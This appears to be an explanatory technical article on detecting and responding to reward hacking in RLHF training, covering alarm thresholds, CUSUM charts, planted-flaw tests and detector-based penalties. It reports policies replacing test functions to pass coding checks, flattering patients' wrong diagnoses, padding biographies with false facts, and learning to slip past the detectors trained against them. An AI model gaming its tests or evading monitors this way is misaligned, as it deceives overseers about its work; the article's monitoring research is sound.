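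Some metrics cannot distinguish a hacked run from a healthy one at any threshold. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* considers two training runs with the same prompts, answers and rewards. In one run every rewarded answer is correct, and in the other some are hacks. A monitor that uses only this record makes the same decision in both runs, so its sensitivity in the hacked run equals its false-alarm rate in the healthy one.

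### Choosing a limit from the costs

Let $P$ be the probability that a run is hacked, given the metric's current value. If the developer ignores the metric, the expected cost is $P$ times the cost of a miss. If the developer raises an alarm, the expected cost is $1-P$ times the cost of a false alarm. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

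Suppose an alarm leads to a review with 2,500 human comparisons at $1 each, and missing a case of reward hacking wastes $50,000 of further training before a final check finds it. The formula gives a threshold of 2,500 / 52,500, or about a 5% probability of reward hacking, so the developer should order a review even when the run is 94% likely to be healthy.

Turning this probability into a limit requires knowing how the metric behaves in both kinds of run. In the simplest case, the metric has a normal distribution with the same standard deviation in hacked and healthy runs, but its average is $d$ standard deviations higher in hacked ones. The best limit, in standard deviations above the healthy average, is then

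$$t = \frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}}{p\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The table uses $d=2$, a base rate of 10% and the costs above.

| Limit (standard deviations) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 18% | $1,240 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 25% | $1,030 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 37% | $1,150 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 71% | $2,550 |
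| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 93% | $4,210 |

The best limit under the formula is 0.6, at which nearly three in four alarms are false. Airbnb accepts a similar ratio, reviewing about five flagged experiments for each one it stops. A limit of three standard deviations, the traditional choice in factory quality control, has the best precision in the table, but its expected loss is four times that of the best limit because it misses most of the hacked runs.

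The best limit depends on the base rate and on what happens after an alarm. It rises from 0.6 to 1.8 if only one run in 100 is hacked. At the original base rate, it rises to 2.1 if an alarm ends the run automatically and a false alarm wastes $50,000 of good training. An alarm that only calls for a review should therefore have a much lower limit than one that stops training.

### Two opposite rules for several metrics

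A developer who monitors ten metrics has to combine them into one decision. One rule is to continue unless some metric has become significantly worse. If the metrics are independent and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy model is

$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Testing each of the ten metrics at 0.5% keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the metrics are independent. But each test then needs stronger evidence of harm, so it misses more hacking.

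The opposite rule is to continue only if every metric passes a non-inferiority test, which means the data rule out a loss as large as that metric's margin. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that this rule needs no correction to the significance level for the number of metrics. If a model has breached one margin, it passes the test for that metric at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass other tests can only make it less likely to pass overall.

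A good model, however, has an extra chance to fail with every guardrail. If each test has 80% power, meaning that a model with no loss on that metric passes 80% of the time, the chance of passing five independent tests is $0.8^5$, or 33%. With ten tests it is 11%. The developer can restore the overall power by dividing the accepted failure rate among the tests. For an overall failure rate of 20% and five guardrails, each test gets 4%, so each needs 96% power. This takes nearly twice as much data per metric, since

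$$\left(\frac{1.645+1.751}{1.645+0.842}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

Schultzberg and colleagues checked this in simulations with five guardrails. When the metrics were independent, unchanged models passed all five tests 33% of the time without the correction and 88% of the time with a slightly stricter version that also accounts for deterioration and quality tests. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the models passed 77% of the time even without a correction. Real guardrail metrics are probably partly correlated, so the correction is safe but may require more data than necessary.

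For training runs, the first rule suits frequent, lightweight checks, because demanding proof of safety at every checkpoint would stop most healthy runs. The second suits a few important decisions, such as whether to release a model, which should require strong evidence of safety.

### Checking the same run 20 times

Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this increase for medical trials in which researchers test the accumulated data at regular intervals. If each test uses a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. Using a 0.75% level for each test reduces the chance over 20 tests to 5%, provided the researchers fix the number of tests in advance.

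These figures apply when each look includes all the earlier data, so that successive results are similar. False alarms usually build up faster in a training run, because each checkpoint is a different policy and the developer has to score new answers from it. If each of 20 checkpoints is tested at the 5% level and the errors are independent, a healthy run has a $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. Bringing that chance down to 5% requires testing each checkpoint at a level of about 0.26%. Reusing the same prompts or stored reference answers makes the errors correlated, so the true chance is below 64%.

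Checking ten metrics at 20 checkpoints takes 200 tests. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, at least one false alarm is almost certain. The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level to 0.025% per test, but then only a very large change would trigger an alarm.

Sequential tests are more efficient when data about one fixed quantity arrive over time, as when raters spend several days comparing the same two checkpoints. A group sequential test divides the permitted error rate among a series of planned looks, accounting for the overlap between them. An always-valid test lets the developer look as often as they like and stop at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed this method for A/B tests whose owners watch the results continuously.

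Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares these methods in simulations with 500 users per group and a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A single test at the end would detect this difference about 93% of the time.

| Method | Power with 14 looks | Power with 56 looks | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential test | 90% | 89% | A good estimate of the final sample size |
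| Always-valid test | 72% | 74–75% | A choice of tuning parameter |
| Bonferroni correction | 75% | 62% | A maximum number of looks |

The table gives the results for well-chosen settings. Group sequential testing loses little power, but its false-positive rate rose from 5% to about 7% when the experiment ran well past its planned size. It is the best of the three for a scheduled batch of human ratings, where the developer knows how many ratings there will be. Always-valid tests make more sense when that number is unknown.

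The choice between conventional and always-valid tests also matters for human comparisons. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which people repeatedly choose between two options but have no real preference for any feature, and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced far too many false positives, while always-valid tests kept the false positive rate below 5%.

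All these methods assume that the quantity being tested stays the same while data accumulate. This holds for two fixed checkpoints, but a policy that is still training keeps changing, so ratings from checkpoint 5 should not count as evidence about checkpoint 15.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart looks for a change over time. At each checkpoint, the developer calculates how many standard deviations the metric lies from its usual value in the harmful direction, and calls this $z_i$. The chart then adds up the deviations, after subtracting a small allowance $a$ each time:

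$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}+z_i-a)$$

The sum starts at zero and never falls below it. In a healthy run, the allowance makes the sum drift back to zero, while a persistent change makes it climb. The developer raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit $h$.

Suppose $a=0.5$ and $h=4$, and the deviations at seven checkpoints are 0.3, −0.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.6. The sum goes 0, 0, 0.9, 1.6, 2.9, 3.5, 4.6, which sets off an alarm at the seventh checkpoint even though no single deviation is large enough to attract attention.

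If the deviations are independent and normal, this chart has roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm over 20 checkpoints. Testing each checkpoint separately gives the same overall rate if the limit is 2.8 standard deviations. The next table compares how many checkpoints each method takes, on average, to detect a sudden, lasting change.

| Size of the change (standard deviations) | Separate tests | CUSUM chart |
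|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

With a separate test at each checkpoint, a run of 20 checkpoints would probably finish before a change of one standard deviation caused an alarm. The CUSUM chart is slower than separate tests only for large jumps, such as a collapse into nonsense. A developer can use both, with a high limit on single values to catch sudden failures and a CUSUM chart to catch gradual ones, as long as the error rate is set for the two combined.

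### EvalStop

Another simple rule is to stop training when an evaluation score keeps falling. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule for cloud services that fine-tune models for many customers. The system ends an RLHF run after two consecutive declines in the score, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer.

The system was tested in a simulator with 200 fine-tuning jobs at a time, 80% of them RLHF runs. In about 60% of those runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising, apart from random noise. The system measured the score after every 15% of training and had no data on which runs were hacked.

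EvalStop had a precision of 98.3%, a sensitivity of 99.3% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. But the published false-alarm rates seem to include other kinds of fine-tuning job among the healthy runs. A rival rule that stopped every RLHF run partway through should have a false-alarm rate of 100% among healthy RLHF runs, but its published rate is 64.5%. Dividing the other rates by 64.5% gives estimates for healthy RLHF runs alone.

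| Rule for stopping | Sensitivity | Published false-alarm rate | Estimate for healthy RLHF runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every RLHF run at 65% of training | 100% | 64.5% | 100% | 57.1% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 38% | 57.0% |
| Two declines in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 98.3% |

The rule based on training loss flags 38% of hacked runs and 38% of healthy ones, so it does no better than chance. EvalStop is still far better with the revised rate, but if one in 100 runs is hacked, the revision would lower its precision from 40% to 30%.

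Waiting for two declines delays the alarm. EvalStop saved 9.9% of the planned computing time with evaluations after every 15% of training, 24.1% with evaluations every 5%, and 0.7% with evaluations every 30%. Requiring four declines instead of two cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to two, because most hacked runs ended before their score could fall four times.

### What the simulator cannot show

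The simulated evaluation score equals true quality plus random noise, with no shared error, so every hacked run eventually produces a visible decline in the score. The 99.3% sensitivity therefore applies only to hacking that the evaluator can detect.

The false-alarm rate depends just as heavily on how healthy runs behave. In the simulator they improve until the end, but a real run can level off and still be healthy. Suppose the true score is constant and the noise at each evaluation is independent. Any three successive scores then have a one-in-six chance of showing two consecutive declines. The chance of this happening at least once is 60% in seven evaluations and 97% in 20. Evaluating more often, which saved computing time in the simulator, would make this problem worse. A developer could avoid it by counting only declines larger than the noise, or by using a CUSUM chart.

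EvalStop was less accurate when scores were noisier, even if healthy runs improved steadily. Scores fell by a total of 0.10 to 0.30 in hacked runs, and when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.12, sensitivity dropped to 69.6% and precision to 81.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise would probably raise the false-alarm rate further, and say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

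The early-stopping experiment in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* used real training runs, but too few to estimate how often an outlier alarm would stop a healthy run.

### Learning what is normal from healthy runs

To set alarm thresholds, a developer needs to know how much a metric varies when nothing is wrong. A confidence interval from one evaluation covers only sampling error, the variation from using one set of prompts and answers instead of another. It doesn't cover the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

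*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, which changed the data order and the starting values of some weights. The variation between training runs was about twice the benchmark's sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their experiments to resolve.

If the spread between runs is twice the sampling error, the total spread is $\sqrt{1+2^2} \approx 2.2$ times the sampling error. A limit set to give 5% false alarms based on sampling error alone will then flag about 23% of healthy runs.

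A few repeated runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for three RL runs with different seeds, a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.5 to 6.3 points. With ten runs and the same estimate, it would be 0.7 to 1.8. Because of this uncertainty, a 1% false-alarm rate for a single check requires a limit 4.1 estimated standard deviations above the average of five healthy runs, or 3.0 above the average of ten. If the developer knew the true average and spread, the limit would be 2.3 standard deviations above the average.

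The developer also has to compare runs at the same stage of training, because KL divergence and answer length can rise throughout a healthy run. This requires an average and a standard deviation for each checkpoint, not one for the whole run. Someone also has to confirm that the runs in the collection were healthy, ideally with careful human ratings, because the behaviour of any hacked runs would be counted as normal.

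The usual formulas for CUSUM charts understate the false-alarm rate because successive checkpoints are not independent. If a healthy run's answers are slightly long throughout, the chart adds up the deviations as if each were new evidence.

A simple way to set the limit is to calculate the chart for each healthy run and note its highest value. If the developer has 19 of these peaks and trains another healthy run in the same way, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest peak, so setting the limit at the highest of the 19 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole new run. This method doesn't assume normality or independence, and it already allows for checking every checkpoint. The averages and standard deviations used in the chart should come from runs outside these 19, or the 19 peaks will look too low.

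### Measuring sensitivity with deliberately hacked runs

Healthy runs show how often the detector raises false alarms, but not how often it catches hacking. To measure how often it catches hacking, a developer can add a known flaw to the reward and check whether the detector flags the hacking that results.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets researchers see when a policy starts to earn reward from a bonus instead of from the quality of its answers. One AI judge scores each answer, and this score serves as the measure of quality. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

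They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each of the four features on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, so planting a flaw does not guarantee hacking. Policies found the bonus sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478.

The speed of the change also varied. In most hacked runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The fixed format was harder for the model to produce, and its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. A good test of a monitoring plan should include both fast and slow changes, since a limit on single values may miss the slow ones even if it catches the fast ones.

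The researchers also tested detectors that could read the answers and the rewards but not the separate quality score. Two AI monitors examined sampled steps one at a time, and each missed three of the six hacked runs. One of them also placed the start of hacking at step 332 in a run where it began at step 478. An AI agent that compared early and late answers and ran its own calculations found hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps in locating the start. But it worked on completed logs, so the 20-step error does not measure how quickly it would raise an alarm during training. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, which could have given some evidence about false alarms.

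Replaying stored text takes less compute than training new policies. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), researchers passed 553 labelled answers through trained models and checked whether their detectors still recognised the hacks. They note that this doesn't test whether the detectors catch hacks in text the trained models write themselves. A developer can use replay to reject poor detectors early, then test the better ones on live runs.

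Testing a detector on only a few runs leaves its error rates uncertain. If it catches all of $n$ hacked runs, the developer can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to that kind of hacking is at least $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 61% for six runs, 74% for ten and 90% for 29. Showing with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1.5% takes about 200 healthy runs without an alarm. Few developers can run that many, so a plan should not depend on such a low rate.

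### A worked monitoring plan

The following plan is for a PPO run with 20 checkpoints, spaced evenly in the square root of the KL divergence. It keeps the earlier assumptions that 10% of runs are hacked, a review costs $2,500 and hacking that goes unnoticed until the end wastes $50,000 of training. The figures are illustrative.

| Metric | Schedule and sample | What counts against the run |
|---|---|---|
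| Held-out reward model's score, relative to the reference model | Every checkpoint, 1,000 prompts | Lower than in healthy runs |
| Answer length | Every checkpoint, same answers | Higher than in healthy runs |
| Reference perplexity | Every checkpoint, same answers | Higher or lower than in healthy runs |
| Factual accuracy | Every checkpoint, 1,000 questions; 2,700 at checkpoints 10 and 20 | Lower than in healthy runs; at checkpoints 10 and 20, a loss of 2 points not ruled out |
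| Human win rate | Checkpoints 10 and 20, 4,300 comparisons each | A loss of 5 points not ruled out |

For frequent checks, the developer keeps one CUSUM chart for each of the first four metrics except perplexity, which has two because it can rise or fall. If any chart crosses its limit, raters compare the current checkpoint with the last approved one.

The developer sets the alarm limit using nine healthy runs of the same recipe. Five are used to estimate the usual value and standard deviation of each metric at each checkpoint. For each of the other four, the developer records the highest value on any chart, then uses the largest of these four values as the limit for every chart. A new healthy run has a 20% chance of exceeding this limit at least once across all metrics and checkpoints, so no further correction is needed. False alarms cost an average of 0.9 × 0.2 × $2,500, or $450, per run.

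The 20% false-alarm rate is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. When only four runs set the limit, there is a 10% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 44%. The developer should add later healthy runs to the calibration set and recalculate the limit before the next run.

A sample of 1,000 prompts is usually enough for these charts because more prompts do not reduce the variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between runs and 1 between individual answers. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error is 0.032 and the total error is 0.059. Using 10,000 prompts would lower the total only to 0.051.

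Scheduled decisions are made at checkpoints 10 and 20, where training or release goes ahead only if both factual accuracy and the human win rate pass a non-inferiority test. Checkpoint 10 is compared with checkpoint 5, when earlier runs were still improving, and checkpoint 20 is compared with checkpoint 10. Both tests could pass even if quality fell by almost the full margin each time, so the developer has to choose margins small enough that the combined loss would be tolerable.

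A healthy run has to pass four tests in all. To give it at least an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs 95% power. If raters are right 75% of the time, a true loss of 5 points in the win rate appears as 2.5 points, and the required number of comparisons is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.645)^2 \times 0.25}{0.025^2} \approx 4{,}300$$

For factual accuracy, both checkpoints answer the same questions. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the questions, ruling out a loss of 2 percentage points takes $10.8 \times 0.10 / 0.02^2$, or about 2,700 questions.

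The two rounds of human comparisons cost about $8,600, while without any monitoring, hacking would waste an average of $5,000 of training per run. The comparisons are therefore worth paying for only if releasing a hacked model would do much greater harm than the wasted training.

Before relying on the charts, the developer trains ten policies with planted flaws, including flattery, padding and unsupported confidence, and checks that an alarm goes off within three checkpoints of when the hacking starts. If the charts miss several of these runs, the developer can lower the limit and accept that there will be more alarms to review, or replace a metric that barely moved.

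## What should follow an alarm, and what happens when training uses the metric?

With a low alarm limit, most alarms are false, so the first response should take little effort. Each later response in the table takes more effort and requires stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence needed first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read samples | The alarm alone | An hour or two |
| Confirm with a more expensive measure | Reading suggests a hack or can't rule one out | About 2,500 human comparisons |
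| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Raters prefer the earlier checkpoint's answers | The training since then |
| Collect new labels and refit the reward model | The reward model misranks current answers that raters rank correctly | 1,000 or more labels and another run |
| Change the objective | Raters themselves favour the fault, or it returns after refitting | A new reward to design and test |

A reader who reads 60 answers has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a hack that affects 5% of the model's answers. Reading can also reveal a faulty measurement, such as a changed length limit. It can't rule out fluent hacks, because most readers would miss a well-written answer that recommends the wrong medicine.

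The measurement used to confirm an alarm should use new answers and an evaluator that makes different errors from the original one. The value that set off the alarm was probably extreme partly by chance, so repeating the same measurement will often give a better result even if the policy hasn't changed.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes the damage but not its cause. If the reward still favours the hack, further training will probably produce it again. The developer should stop there or change something before continuing.

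### Refitting the reward model

New labels help when the reward model mispredicts what raters want, which shows up as low agreement between the reward model and raters on the current policy's answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of relabelling and retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold reward model compared the latest policy's answers for each of 1,000 instructions, and they fitted a new proxy reward model and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it. The proxy's scores moved closer to the gold scores with each round, but gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

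Fitting each reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest comparisons. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimised policy usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who refits the reward model should therefore also return the policy to a checkpoint from before the hacking.

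The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, so the experiment doesn't account for human raters' mistakes. If raters themselves like flattery, the developer has to ask them a different question or change the objective.

### A falling score can mean the policy has improved

Before refitting, a developer should make sure that the evaluator has really become worse. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, describe a test that gives the wrong impression. Suppose an answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the right format, and a developer tests a format checker by how well its scores separate successes from failures. Let $q$ be the share of failures that are in the right format. A perfect format checker always ranks a success above a badly formatted answer, but can only guess between a success and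 a well-formatted wrong answer. Its AUROC is therefore

$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\frac{q}{2}$$

On school mathematics problems, training raised a policy's success rate from 30% to 65%. It also raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, because almost all the remaining failures were well formatted. By the formula, even a perfect checker's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.52. The real checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it still recognised badly formatted answers almost perfectly.

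Refitting checkers in response can make them much worse. In another experiment, checkers were used to detect signal-processing designs that exceeded memory and delay limits. After the researchers refitted them to the current policy's outputs, labelled by overall success, their AUROC on this task fell from 1.00 to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision-tree models. Labelling the outputs by whether they exceeded the limits prevented most of the loss, but one of the four checkers still fell to 0.77 because the improved policy produced too few failures to learn from. Adding an equal number of the original policy's outputs kept all four at 1.00.

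These checkers were much smaller than a typical reward model, and a larger model might forget less. But the result is consistent with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling old and new comparisons works best. A developer should keep examples of past hacks, test the reward model on them, and include them in every refit.

### Choosing a checkpoint is mild optimisation

A guardrail metric loses some of its value as soon as a developer uses it to pick the best checkpoint. Suppose the true quality of $k$ checkpoints varies with a standard deviation of $s$, and the evaluation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $e$. If both are normally distributed, the highest score exceeds the average by

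$$\kappa_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$$

in expectation, where $\kappa_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. As in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of this lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give values of $\kappa_k$ of about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

The next table assumes that true win rates vary by 1 percentage point and that the noise is 2 points, which is about what 600 comparisons per checkpoint would give.

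| Checkpoints | Apparent lead of the best (points) | Real lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

Selecting the top-scoring checkpoint is still worthwhile, because it is better than average. But four-fifths of its apparent lead is noise, so its score overstates its quality. Scoring it again on fresh prompts removes this bias, but does not correct errors that persist across prompts, such as a judge's tendency to score flattery highly.

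Reusing a small test set can make the bias large. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), privately testing 20 versions of a model and publishing the best raised the expected score on LMArena's leaderboard by about 50 points.

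Selection bias can also be small. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured it in software that tries many prediction models on the same test data. The bias grew with the number of models but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicted. The models shared the same test examples, so much of their noise was shared too and did not affect which one won. Checkpoints that answer the same prompts should benefit in the same way. However, *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and candidates are nearly equal in quality, as neighbouring checkpoints often are.

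### Constrained RLHF

One way to avoid over-exploiting a reward is to find the level at which it stops tracking quality and train only up to that level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this level the proxy point.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of text quality and diversity as a substitute for human evaluation. They first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, the evaluation score rose with the reward and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the scores from all ten runs to find the best combination of the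 two rewards. This combination differed from the two separate peaks because the rewards are correlated.

In the most successful version, training keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while holding each reward $r_i$ at its proxy point $\theta_i$. It maximises

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \xi_i\,\big(r_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big)$$

and adjusts each weight $\xi_i$ as it goes. The weight rises while the reward is below its proxy point and falls while the reward is above it. It can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down. An ordinary weighted sum would keep pushing both rewards up indefinitely.

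This method achieved a higher evaluation score than PPO with fixed weights, and its performance was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse, as did using the two separate peaks. Finding the thresholds therefore requires fairly accurate measurements of quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs some access to the true objective. To reduce the computation required, they developed a version that searches for the thresholds during a single run, checking the evaluation score periodically.

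The evidence comes from one small model and one task. The researchers used the same evaluation score to set the thresholds and judge the results, so it was not a held-out check. They also tuned PPO's weights over ten runs, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show that people would prefer the replies. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single learned reward model, repeating the search for the proxy point several times and using the most cautious result.

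### Penalising or filtering flagged answers

A developer can also use a detector in training, either as a penalty that subtracts reward from each flagged answer or as a filter that leaves flagged answers out of the update. Both optimise against the detector much more strongly than choosing among 16 checkpoints does. With 256 answers per step and 400 steps, about 100,000 of the detector's judgements influence training. Including the detector directly in the loss is stronger still, because the gradient then shows which changes to the policy would lower the detector's score.

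Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested penalties and filtering on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with ten random seeds per experiment. They used three tasks:

- **Coding.** The model could pass by replacing the function that tested its program.
- **Medical chat.** Agreeing with a patient's incorrect diagnosis earned half the reward of a correct answer.
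- **Biographies.** Adding many facts raised the reward even if some were false.

The detectors were an AI judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On the coding task, the model still learned to hack in most runs when training used either detector as a simple penalty. The trained models also solved fewer problems than a model trained without the loophole.

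The pattern of the detector's errors mattered more than its accuracy before training. The researchers simulated detectors by flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels at random. These simulated detectors did as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy, because real detectors make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, while random errors give the policy nothing to exploit.

The rewards show how accurate a detector with random errors needs to be. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing, and a flag cost 3. If the detector is right with probability $a$ and honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, the expected rewards are

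$$\text{hack: } 3.5-3a \qquad\qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+3p-3(1-a)$$

With $a=0.9$ and $p=0.35$, a hack earns a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. An honest attempt earns more whenever $a > 1-p/2$, so the detector must be more than 82.5% accurate if the model solves 35% of the problems, but only more than 75% accurate if it solves half. This is consistent with another of Wong and colleagues' results: without a detector, the model learned to hack in every run on the hardest problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set.

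One run is not enough to test an intervention. Given that 60%, a useless intervention on the easier problems would appear to work in a single run 40% of the time, and in three out of three runs 6% of the time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which tested similar methods on coding and medical chat, also names imperfect detection and variation between runs as the main difficulties. Its best interventions matched the performance of training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

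Wong and colleagues then lowered the alarm limits, added easier problems, and either used a stronger judge or filtered with the probe. On medical chat, these changes reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole. On biographies, the judge reduced hacking by 86 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged. No method eliminated hacking without reducing performance.

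### Should training use guardrail metrics?

Developers who can already detect a fault have good reason to train against it, because waiting for an alarm wastes computation and may leave the policy beyond recovery. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* reports a coding experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model in which guiding training with a detector prepared beforehand kept hacking near zero, even when training lasted twice as long. The guided model also solved more unseen problems honestly than one trained without guidance.

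The main argument against training on the metric is that it can weaken the detector. A low reading may then mean either that the policy has stopped hacking or that the detector now misses it. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in those runs, fell by 30% to 34%, so keeping a similar judge in reserve would have given limited protection. Training against one fault can also encourage another, as when Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model more overconfident. And once a measure is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent check, as happened with user approval for GPT-4o.

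Which argument matters more depends on what else can detect the fault. Training on a metric is reasonable if the developer has another reliable way to detect the same fault. If no other metric detects it, training on this one could leave the developer unable to see the fault at all.

### Keeping some metrics sealed

A compromise is to use different metrics for training, monitoring and release decisions. For sycophancy, training might penalise flattery that one AI judge detects. Developers could monitor checkpoints with praise counts and a judge from another model family. They would use a sealed set of expert ratings, on prompts they have never examined, only to decide on release.

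*PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, separates these uses. The researchers chose checkpoints by the training reward on a fixed set of held-out questions and did not use the final benchmarks for selection. The training reward may overstate the selected checkpoint's quality, but the benchmarks can still show whether it is good.

Even a small sealed set helps. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so detecting a small improvement would take several hundred questions.

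Developers also need to limit how often they consult a sealed metric. If they adjust the training and retest after each failed release test, every attempt gives a harmful model another chance to pass. As with repeated checks of a training run, they can fix the number of attempts in advance and make each test stricter the more attempts they allow. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) formalizes such a limit with Thresholdout, an algorithm that answers questions about the sealed data until a fixed budget runs out.

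Once developers read the failures in a sealed set and train the model to correct them, they need new prompts for the next decision. If the correction also targeted the sealed evaluator's particular preferences, they need a new evaluator too.
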